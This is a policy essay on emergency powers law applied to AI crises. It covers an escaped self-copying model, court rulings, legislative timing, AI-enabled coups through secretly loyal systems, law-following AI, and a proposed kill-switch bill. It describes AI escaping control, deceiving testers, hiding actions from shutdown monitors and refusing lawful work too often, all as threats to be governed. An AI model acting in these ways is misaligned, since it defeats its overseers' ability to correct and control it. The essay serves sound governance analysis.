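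In *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal held that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that existing laws could not deal with the protests. It also found two violations of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The protest ban violated freedom of expression because it criminalised people even if they had not breached the peace. The order to banks violated the protection against unreasonable searches because it made them disclose customers' property without a warrant or a clear procedure.

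The government sought permission to appeal in March (CFJC Today, 2026), and the Supreme Court granted it on 22 October. Government lawyers accuse the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (The Canadian Press, *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026). Howard Sapers of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), which is defending the ruling, accepts that emergency powers are necessary in extreme circumstances but says they also threaten the rule of law (CCLA, *Emergencies Act Case*, 2026).

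The government's complaint has some merit, since Mosley himself had sympathy for ministers who had to decide quickly. But the court has to decide whether the information they had then met the test in the act. If judges could never rule against a decision made in a hurry, that test would mean little. The Commons vote only let the emergency continue and did not settle the matter. In 1861, by contrast, the American Congress passed a statute that made Lincoln's orders valid.

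### What a later vote can undo

Order A, the shutdown of the machines running the escaped model, suits approval after the fact. Officials act on Friday evening, and the legislature has until the following Friday to approve. If it refuses, the cloud companies switch the machines back on.

A statute would work much better here than an openly illegal order. Lincoln could rely on soldiers to obey him, but a minister who wants machines switched off has to rely on private companies. Like Captain Little, these companies could be sued for obeying an unlawful order, in their case by their customers, and the government might take years to reimburse them. Their lawyers could easily spend the first night arguing about this while the model copied itself. A statute could protect companies that obey in good faith and compensate their customers, whether or not the legislature later approves the order.

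During the shutdown, officials might want to erase the developer's original weights so that the model cannot escape again, but nobody could restore them if the legislature then refused to approve the order. The Civil Contingencies Act would not help the developer much, because it does not undo what officials did before their regulations lapsed. An AI law should therefore let officials isolate machines and seal copies of the model during the first week, but not destroy the last copy. The sealed copy could stay on a disconnected machine under a court's control, and would also be evidence of how the model escaped.

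Disclosure causes the same problem for Order B, the inspection of cloud providers. Canada could unfreeze the bank accounts, but officials still knew what the banks had told them. The law could require cloud providers to preserve all their logs from the first hour, but let inspectors read only the records of machines they had specific reasons to suspect. A search of everyone else's records would wait for the vote.

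The legislature should approve Order C, the halt to all large training runs, before it begins. A halt that the legislature rejected after a week would do limited damage, because developers can save their work and resume. But legislators would probably leave an existing halt in place, since anyone who voted to lift it would risk being blamed for the next escape. Months later, no vote could restore developers' lead over foreign competitors.

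Even for Order A, approval may come too easily. Suppose the copies stop running on Saturday. Few legislators will want to condemn the minister the following Friday, even if the copies crashed because of a bug and the shutdown made no difference. The Canadian House of Commons voted when the streets were already clear. If the copies keep spreading, legislators might instead blame the minister for a shutdown that was sensible when it was ordered.

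The legislature could hold two votes. In the first week, it would decide only whether the shutdown should continue. Several months later, after an inquiry had reported what officials knew when they gave the order, it would decide whether they deserved an indemnity. The second vote should take place even if the government had already lifted the shutdown, so that ministers could not avoid it as Trudeau avoided a Senate vote. The government should not choose who leads the inquiry. Trudeau's cabinet appointed Rouleau, which gave critics an easy reason to doubt his conclusion.

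## Whether legislatures and courts can act in time, and whether they say no

Renewal votes, sunset clauses and seven-day approval rules all need legislators to act in time and sometimes refuse to approve or extend emergency powers. Posner and Vermeule expect legislators to act too late and not to refuse, and they expect judges to act even later. Ackerman's scheme and Canada's Emergencies Act are based on the assumption that legislators can act in time and say no. Past emergencies can settle part of this disagreement, because they show how long legislatures and courts took and what they decided.

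### How quickly legislatures have voted

| Emergency | Clock starts | Main vote | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, martial law | Declaration, 3 December 2024 | 4 December | About 2½ hours | Voted to end it |
| United States, bank failures | Bill reaches Congress, 9 March 1933 | 9 March | Under 8 hours | Approved |
| Britain, steelworks closure | Recall of Parliament announced, 11 April 2025 | 12 April | About a day | Approved |
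| United States, terrorism | Attacks, 11 September 2001 | 14 September | 3 days | Approved force, on narrower terms than requested |
| France, terrorism | Declaration, 13 November 2015 | 19 November | 6 days | Extended |
| Canada, truckers' protests | Declaration, 14 February 2022 | 21 February | 7 days | Commons approved |
| United States, bank bailout | Treasury's request, 20 September 2008 | 3 October | 13 days | Approved after one rejection |
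| United States, border wall | Declaration, 15 February 2019 | 14 March | 27 days | Voted to end it, then vetoed |

These are well-known cases and may not be typical, but they show that a legislature can pass a law within a day. The British case is the closest to Order A, the shutdown of the machines running an escaped model. The Chinese owner of the Scunthorpe steelworks was about to run out of raw materials for its blast furnaces, which are very hard to restart once they go cold. The government recalled Parliament from its Easter break, and by Saturday evening ministers could order the company to keep the furnaces running, with criminal penalties for refusing, though the law had no expiry date. A law to switch off a company's machines need not take longer.

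Most of the quick votes gave the government what it wanted. When American legislators resisted, in 2008 and 2019, they took two to four weeks.

A legislature can also avoid voting. Under the National Emergencies Act, any member can propose ending an emergency, and a committee has 15 calendar days to deal with the proposal. To protect the emergencies behind President Trump's first tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, the House majority passed a rule in March 2025 that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for this purpose, so the 15 days never ran out. A deadline that the majority can suspend does little to force a vote when the majority supports the president. This tactic would not extend an emergency that had a sunset clause.

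### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television shortly before 10:30 pm on a Tuesday. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and siding with North Korea. There was no war or uprising. A military decree that took effect at 11 pm banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

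Article 77 of the South Korean constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. The president must notify the National Assembly without delay, and must lift martial law if a majority of all its members (151 of 300) demand it. The article allows special measures affecting the executive and the courts but not the Assembly, so the army had no lawful way to prevent the vote.

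Police blocked the gates of the National Assembly, and some members climbed the fence to get in, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. Special forces arrived by helicopter and broke in through the windows while staff piled furniture against the doors. At about 1 am, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, including 18 from President Yoon's own party. The soldiers began to withdraw. The constitution required Yoon to comply at once, but he did not announce the end of martial law until about 4:30 am, three and a half hours after the vote.

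The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, a week after a first attempt failed because most of his party stayed away. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

The vote succeeded partly because the rules let one chamber end the emergency by a simple majority, without the president's signature. It also succeeded partly by luck, because Yoon's opponents had the votes. Of the 190 members present, 172 came from outside his party. If his party had controlled the Assembly, ending the emergency under the same article would have required many of its members to vote against him in the middle of the night.

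Many members were close enough to reach the building, and their phones and the news broadcasts still worked. Air controllers delayed the helicopters for about forty minutes. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag members out. Yoon denied this, and the troops never did so. The Constitutional Court gave much of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

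This is good evidence against the claim that legislatures are always too slow, but the emergency was unusually easy to judge because people in Seoul could see that there was no war. In the test case, members would have to decide, perhaps on the basis of a secret briefing at midnight, whether an AI model had really escaped. An attack on phone networks, or a government order to shut them down, might also stop members from finding out that they had to meet.

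### What the cross-national data show

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied emergencies in a much larger set of countries. They score each constitution on six points. Three measure how hard it is to declare an emergency, based on who can declare it, who must agree and what grounds are allowed. The other three measure the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. Bjørnskov and Voigt then compare these scores with what governments did, allowing for differences such as income and type of government.

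The rules seem to affect how often governments declare emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when declaring one is easier. They found no such pattern for political turmoil, which is discouraging because turmoil is when a leader has the most to gain from extra power. Countries with no emergency clause in their constitution declared emergencies more often than countries with one, so omitting such a clause does not prevent emergency rule.

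Governments also break the rules on emergencies fairly often. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. *State of Emergency* explains that these are cases where a government declared an emergency improperly, exceeded its emergency powers, or kept the emergency going past the constitutional limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies did.

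More surprisingly, unlawful emergencies were more likely where a second chamber had to approve the declaration. Perhaps governments facing two votes are more tempted to skip them. But more requirements also give a government more ways to break the constitution, so the same behaviour may be unlawful in one country and lawful in another. The finding supports keeping approval simple, but it is only weak evidence for removing the requirement altogether.

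Part of this pattern reversed during the pandemic, when democracies were substantially more likely than other countries to have unlawful emergencies, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) in *Covid and the Constitution*. The risk of unlawful behaviour was higher in countries with more permissive emergency clauses and, for reasons that are hard to explain, in countries with a stronger rule of law. Emergencies are even harder to count because many governments issued decrees instead of declaring an emergency, as Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) report in *This Time is Different?*. A count of declarations would therefore miss something like the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

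Bjørnskov and Voigt also tested whether strong emergency powers save lives. They studied natural disasters because governments do not cause them, using up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After allowing for the number of people each disaster affected, they found more deaths where the constitution gave the government more emergency power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference.

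They read the result as evidence that governments misuse these powers. They may be right, but the pattern was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused deaths, we would expect deaths to rise mainly after declarations. The clauses may instead be more common in countries that handle disasters badly for some other reason, such as weak local government. The estimates for declared emergencies are also imprecise.

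Research on democratic decline has the same problem. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Declaring an emergency probably contributes to the erosion, but a crisis bad enough to prompt a declaration may damage a democracy anyway. Researchers cannot assign constitutions or crises to countries at random. A strong legislature may also deter a president from declaring an emergency, and that success never appears in a list of declarations.

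### How long courts take

Courts sometimes act as quickly as legislatures. On 27 January 2017 President Trump barred travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries, and the next evening a judge in Brooklyn temporarily stopped officials from deporting those who had already landed. A final ruling takes longer. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He told Congress that it could overrule him, and Congress did nothing. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days after the seizure order.

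The challenge to Trump's emergency tariffs was much slower. He used IEEPA, the economic sanctions law, to tax imports from nearly every country, and announced the broadest tariffs in April 2025. The Court of International Trade ruled them unlawful eight weeks later. But the courts paused such rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the tariffs stayed in force. The Supreme Court struck them down six to three on 20 February 2026. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

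The Court ruled against a president on a policy he cared about deeply, which counts against the view that judges always defer in an emergency. But the tariffs had by then been in force for most of a year, and the justices decided only what the president could do once he had declared an emergency, not whether there was a real one.

### What the tariff ruling means for AI powers

IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports in which foreigners have an interest. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that "regulate" does not include the power to tax. The act lists nine verbs, including "block", "prevent" and "prohibit", and none of them is about raising money. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, which has always named tariffs or duties when delegating that power to a president.

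This part of the ruling does little to stop an AI shutdown. An order forbidding a cloud company to run a foreign customer's programs would "prohibit" a transaction, which is what the act is for. The government would still need to find a foreign interest and deal with the exemption for informational materials. A president who charged developers a fee for each large training run would have a much weaker legal case, because a fee that raises revenue looks like a tax.

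Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president needs clear permission from Congress to use a power of vast economic or political importance. The government had argued that emergency laws should be exempt because they are meant to give the president flexibility. Roberts rejected this, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's warning in the 1952 steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He was also troubled that, on the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop the tariffs.

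Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it had three votes and is not binding. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to reject the tariffs. Scholars disagree about what remains of the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review calls it "more tenuous" than before. An article in Notice & Comment finds wide support on the Court for Barrett's version, which asks how a reasonable reader would understand the statute in context. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* says the Court might shelve the doctrine for a time, though a lower court has since used it against the detention of immigrants without bond hearings.

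Order C, the halt to all large training runs, would be the most vulnerable to this reasoning. No president has used an old trade or communications law to stop an entire industry's research, and the economic cost would be enormous. Order A is narrower and shorter, so a court would be less likely to call it a major question. A court could still find that the statute's plain language doesn't cover the order, for example if the government called a data centre a "facility for wire communication". Roberts also left room for national security arguments, since he stressed that presidents have no inherent authority over tariffs in peacetime but did not say the same of every foreign affairs power.

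A clear AI statute could avoid most of these arguments, but it would also remove a check. The tariff challengers won because the law was vague about what the president could do. If a new law plainly authorised a shutdown, a developer would have to dispute whether the danger was real, and judges are much more reluctant to decide that. The statute should therefore include a condition that a judge can test, such as whether independent engineers have confirmed the escape.

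The legal scholar Aziz Huq would warn against taking too much comfort from one defeat for the president. In *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, an interview with Gultasli, he points to the 2024 ruling that gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution and the 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which he says lets a president remove almost any official in the executive branch. The *Slaughter* decision weakens the case for giving the shutdown power to a separate official, because a president could dismiss anyone who refused to use it or refused to stop using it.

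### The rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two courts reached opposite results in 2026 over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The company's contracts barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, Anthropic refused, and in early March he designated it under two procurement laws. Anthropic sued on 9 March in a California district court and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Only the D.C. Circuit can review designations under one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

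That act contains a small emergency power. An agency head must normally warn a supplier and hear its response before excluding it. If an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency head can exclude the supplier first and hear its response later. The official must also find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, seventeen days after it sued, and temporarily blocked a wider government ban on its products. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to pause a separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. But the judges gave more weight to letting the Pentagon choose its AI suppliers "during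 an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August, Lin issued her final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had supported the Pentagon in the Washington case, objected that she gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

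On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended. Katsas held that giving notice after the exclusion was fair enough, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

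The government had told the appeals court that Lin's ruling concerned a different statute, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The difference in statutes explains how both rulings can stand, but the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. When the government's motive is open to dispute, the outcome may depend heavily on which court hears the case and how much that court trusts the executive.

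The claim of urgency is also debatable. The Pentagon banned other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, yet wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months. If Claude was too risky to allow time for even a short hearing, it is odd to keep using it for that long. The time needed to remove software from a military at war might explain the six months, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not hear Anthropic first.

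The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days of 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline passed on 2 September, three weeks before the appeals court ruled, even though the court had expedited the case. If Anthropic had won, most of the removal should already have happened by then.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

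### Which checks would come in time for the test orders

In the first hours of Order A, the only people who can stop a mistake are usually those carrying it out, such as engineers at the cloud companies. A judge on call could also stop one by checking the list of machines over the telephone, as judges already do with police requests for search warrants at night. For cases too urgent even for that, American surveillance law lets the attorney general start surveillance at once but requires an application to a special court within seven days. A legislature can vote within the same week, and its vote is a real check if it can end the shutdown without the president's signature.

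Courts could review Order B, the inspection of cloud providers, within a few weeks. Lin needed only seventeen days, but the company in her case knew what the government had done. Customers who never hear of the inspections will not sue. The law could send every extension to a judge automatically and provide a paid lawyer with a security clearance to argue for the customers.

Order C would last long enough for the courts to reach a final decision. But even if they struck it down, the government could not give developers back a lost year of training the way it can refund an unlawful tariff with interest. Congress could let developers challenge the halt directly in an appeals court and require a ruling within sixty days. The Supreme Court decided the steel case faster than that in 1952, though that case did not depend on secret technical evidence.

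Criminal trials come too late to stop an abuse of emergency powers. A Seoul court convicted Yoon more than fourteen months after martial law had ended. His sentence may deter another president from sending soldiers into a parliament, but the threat of prison would be a bad way to control Order A. An honest official who feared prosecution for shutting down the wrong machines might wait for certainty while the model kept copying itself.

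## Whether an AI emergency ends, and whether AI strengthens the executive

Votes, deadlines and court rulings are meant to end emergency powers once a crisis has passed. Ackerman expected a frightened public to calm down as the police found the attackers, and supporters of sunset clauses expect legislators to think more clearly after the danger is over. Some writers doubt that AI threats will pass. They also fear that the government's own AI will weaken the soldiers, officials and legislators who might make the government give its powers back.

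### The argument that the emergency will not end

Alan Rozenshtein argues in his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that American emergency powers were limited mainly because crises such as the Civil War, the Great Depression and the attacks of 2001 were rare and receded. AI could change this, he argues, by letting foreign attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The threat would then be constant, and a president could always use it to justify emergency powers.

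In his example, a foreign state uses AI to attack American power, water or banking systems. Within hours the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and the constitution. AI systems begin monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The attack is over in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the monitoring, so it is still in place when the next emergency begins.

Rozenshtein adds that the president's own AI may soon judge what counts as an emergency. That would undermine Rossiter's rule that the people who will hold a power must not decide to create it. Legislators would find it much harder to question a classified system that estimates a 97 percent chance of an attack tonight than a minister who exaggerates a danger. The agency running the system would also choose the level of risk that triggers a warning, and officials who expect blame for missing an attack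 will set it low even in good faith.

The lecture makes past emergencies sound shorter than they were. Rozenshtein himself mentions more than forty continuing national emergencies, and a 2001 authorisation to use force that still supports military operations. Emergency powers outlasted their causes long before AI, so AI would make an old problem worse. Rozenshtein also says courts defer almost automatically when a president invokes national security and an emergency, but four months after the lecture the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs he had used as an example.

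His argument about surveillance is stronger. People who do surveillance have to be paid every year, which gives a budget committee a reason to ask what they are doing. According to Rozenshtein, 20 people using the Pentagon's Project Maven, which analyses video with AI, can do work that once took 2,000. A monitoring system that needs so few people is easy to keep running, and a budget committee can easily forget about it.

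### The argument that it can end

The opposing argument is that an AI incident can be closed like any other. In the test case, engineers can find the machines running the escaped model, disconnect them and fix the flaw that let it out. They can't prove that no copy remains, but a legislature can decide in advance what counts as the end, such as sixty days without a confirmed copy.

Defences also improve. Within weeks of the June order, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked nearly every attempt to use the jailbreak that had prompted the order. Attackers improve too, but Rozenshtein largely asserts, rather than shows, that they will stay ahead. If he is right and the danger lasts, it calls for ordinary regulation. Governments manage the constant risk of plane crashes through permanent safety rules and inspections, without declaring an emergency. On this view, emergency powers would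 cover only the first weeks of an incident, until officials had contained it or the legislature had passed a law.

That division of labour is sensible if serious incidents are rare. Suppose each incident justifies four weeks of emergency powers, counted from the day it happens, and that incidents arrive at random. The country would spend about 7 percent of its time under emergency powers with one incident a year, about 60 percent with one a month, and about 98 percent with one a week. A law meant only for the first weeks after an incident could therefore produce Rozenshtein's permanent emergency even if everyone obeyed the law.

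A legislature could guard against this by limiting how often the executive may declare an emergency, as well as how long each one lasts. An AI law could allow three declarations in any twelve months and require a 60 percent vote before a fourth. Once the executive reached the limit, legislators would also see that the problem was lasting and that they needed to legislate for it.

Ordinary legislation risks making emergency powers permanent, as happened in France in 2017. If a legislature wrote Rozenshtein's network monitoring into ordinary law, people would be watched just as closely as before. But the executive could no longer create the power alone, and opponents could challenge it without having to dispute whether there was an emergency.

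### What happens when leaders need fewer people

Emergency rule needs people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Yoon's martial law failed partly because soldiers and police obeyed him half-heartedly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, asks what happens if a leader no longer needs such people. It considers future AI that is more broadly capable than humans, and describes three ways in which a small group could use it to seize power, even in an established democracy:

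- Open loyalty. A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person, so a coup no longer needs human supporters.
- Secret loyalty. Someone who runs an AI project trains its systems to serve them while appearing normal in tests. The army later installs the same systems in its robots, which carry out the coup.
- Exclusive access. A few people in a company or government control AI that far surpasses humans at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

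Even dictators now depend on other people, because armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and the economy needs workers. If AI could do all these jobs, a general strike might fail, and new rulers could eventually discard the supporters who had helped them take power. An emergency would give a government an excuse to start replacing people, since it could say it had no time to recruit inspectors or properly test the AI systems used in their place.

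People have not been a very reliable safeguard. The troops in Berlin in 1920 sympathised with the rebels, and American soldiers and officials carried out the wartime removal of Japanese Americans. Replacing a whole army would take more robots than any country has. Office work will probably change first, and Rozenshtein thinks existing AI can already do a great deal there. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. He argues that similar tools could search officials' messages for dissent and check every memo against the president's known preferences. Officials would keep their jobs, but objecting or delaying would be much riskier for them.

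Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to their best systems. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers protects a country against one disloyal developer, but it does less against a president who commands every agency that buys from them, so access outside the executive seems more important here. For example, the opposition-led committee in Ackerman's scheme could use its own AI system to read thousands of inspection files before a renewal vote.

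### The double black box

Officials and legislators may also be unable to tell what they are approving. The law professor Ashley Deeks describes this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The outer box is the secrecy that has long surrounded national security. The inner box is the AI, because even its designers can't fully explain how it reaches a result. A legislator with a security clearance can get past the secrecy and still not understand the decision.

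Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center reviewed the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025) and wrote that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data a contractor used to train a system. She also wrote that members of Congress may not know whether an important intelligence report came from AI tools, or why an AI weapon failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

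Speed adds to the problem. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the electricity grid at 3:47 am. An American military system rates the probe 99.7 percent likely to be preparation for an attack. In less than a second, it selects a counterattack, using authority that people had already delegated to it. An officer learns at 3:51 that the operation is over. The president learns of it at breakfast, and the leaders of Congress learn of it later that day, when the story reaches the news.

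No approval rule can work in four minutes. But somebody decided earlier to delegate the authority, and legislators can review that decision at normal speed. A framework statute could make every such delegation lapse after a year and require the military to report each use before asking for a new delegation.

Deeks proposes a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, with reports to Congress like those for covert operations, notice of certain AI decisions, a new joint committee and a ban on AI in nuclear command. Patel doubts that notices will work well, because they require separate, identifiable actions, whereas a system that supports commanders may run continuously. The devices for ending emergencies have the same difficulty, since their time limits start from a declaration. For AI that runs continuously, the time limit would have to start on the day officials authorised the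 system.

Patel is more hopeful about secrecy, because Congress has required the executive to review important rulings of the secret surveillance court for release, and the public has learned from the released rulings how some programmes work. But in 2025 she doubted that technology companies would restrain national security agencies, since the companies were pressing the government to adopt AI. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but the Pentagon then excluded the company, so a refusal by one supplier may not restrain the government for long.

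### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If AI replaces some of the people who might have refused an illegal order, developers could build refusal into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes this and contrasts law-following systems with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it benefits the person they work for. An agency would have to show that a system follows the law before using it in a sensitive government role. Congress could also declare that official acts by an untested system have no legal effect.

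The case for checking beforehand is strong because punishment afterwards works badly on AI. Prison or a lawsuit may deter an official, but a henchman system would be deterred only by trouble for its boss. The victim may also have nobody to sue. The article describes a prison warden who fabricates a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is ruined. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, but an AI warden does not count as a "person" under that law, so he may get nothing. Few participants at a 2025 workshop on the proposal disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters officials, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

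It is harder to say what such a system should do when the law is unclear. It could predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, so government lawyers might tell the system that an order is lawful. If it followed the courts instead, one judge's mistake could change the behaviour of every government AI at once. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

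A system can also refuse too often. The workshop discussed an autonomous weapon that wrongly rejects a lawful target and endangers the soldiers relying on it. In the test case, an AI that isolates cloud machines might stop because of a doubtful privacy clause while the escaped model keeps copying itself. A system is also not guaranteed to obey the law once it is in use, because current training methods often fail and a capable system might deceive its testers.

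The most serious difficulty is that emergencies change the law. Scheppele found that governments that abuse emergencies usually act through decrees and statutes. A law-following system in Berlin in March 1933 would have found that a seemingly valid decree had suspended seven basic rights, and it might have helped with the arrests. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that their proposal could become a tool of repression under an authoritarian government.

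Law-following AI would work better where the legal limits are plain. South Korea's constitution gives martial law no power over the National Assembly, so a law-following system could have refused to help soldiers break into the building. It could also refuse to carry out a shutdown order that had expired, or one renewed with 340 votes when the law required 348. Legislatures that expect AI to carry out emergency orders therefore have another reason to write limits as dates and numbers.

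Anthropic goes beyond the law in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how its models should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the document's comparison of Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A model trained on this rule might refuse to carry out the 1933 decree. But a private company then decides what "illegitimate" means for everyone who uses the model. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) warn in *The Code Is Not the Law* that Anthropic's constitutional language can obscure who holds the power to shape the AI.

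Governments might not buy AI that refuses on such grounds. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, circulated a draft contract clause, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*. The clause would license AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and forbid refusals based on the supplier's "discretionary policies". The law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) that this would affect filters and guardrails that go beyond what the law requires. Under this clause, a model could presumably still refuse an illegal order, but not a lawful one that its developer considered an illegitimate use of power.

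### Switching AI off and taking it over

Some emergency orders stop an AI system, while others give the government models or computing power. An order to stop a system gives the state no additional AI, and when it lapses, the owners switch their machines back on. An order to hand over a model gives the executive a new capability, which somebody must later take away.

A seized AI model is harder to hand back than a factory. Truman gave up the steel mills when he returned them to their owners after the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1952, but a government can return a model and keep a copy of its weights. Agencies may also rely on the model for their daily work by the time the emergency powers are due to end, which gives officials a reason, unrelated to the original danger, to ask for an extension.

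American law may make it easier for the government to take AI for its own use than to stop it. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own contracts first, which might give it priority at a cloud company, but does not let it order a company to stop doing something. An official in a hurry could therefore find better legal support for taking AI, even though that is harder to reverse than stopping it.

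A government can have good reasons for such an order. In the test case, the developer's newest model might be the best tool for finding the escaped copies, and the search might need thousands of chips. The law could let the government use the model on the developer's own servers, for listed tasks only, without receiving the weights. The company would close the account on the expiry date, and a legislative committee could read the log of officials' requests. The government should also check the results with another developer's model, in case the first has hidden flaws or loyalties. The government could rent the chips at the market price, so a long search would require more money from the legislature. Because these orders add to the executive's power, a legislature might require a 60 percent majority from the first vote onward.

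Order A, the shutdown, is meant to stop AI, but it becomes a way of acquiring it if officials study or use the copies they capture. That is another reason to have a court hold the sealed copy. Order B, the inspection of cloud providers, gives the government information, and AI greatly increases what the government can do with that information. Inspectors could once read only a small part of a provider's records, but AI could read all of them. The law should therefore limit which records the government may search, since a shortage of staff will no longer do so.

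Order C, the halt to all large training runs, could strengthen the government if it exempts the government's own projects. Private developers would have to stop while the state trained the next model, perhaps on the chips they could no longer use. A few officials could then have exclusive access to the most capable AI in the country, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. A halt should bind the government too, and independent inspectors should be able to check its data centres.

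## AI emergency powers proposed in 2026, measured against the devices

In mid-July 2026, two weeks after Howard Lutnick lifted his controls on Anthropic's models, Representative Ted Lieu of California proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would let the secretary of homeland security order a large AI company to switch off its model. In Britain, members of the House of Lords asked for a similar power in September, and the government refused.

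### What the Kill Switch Act would do

Most of the bill is about preparation. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would have 90 days to write the detailed rules. CISA would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an older version. This preparation is useful because a legal power to shut down a model only works if someone has the technical means to do it.

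The duties apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The bill would not cover a laboratory that trains huge models but sells nothing.

The emergency power begins when the secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Any of these counts, unless it happens during structured testing:

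- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
- The AI hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
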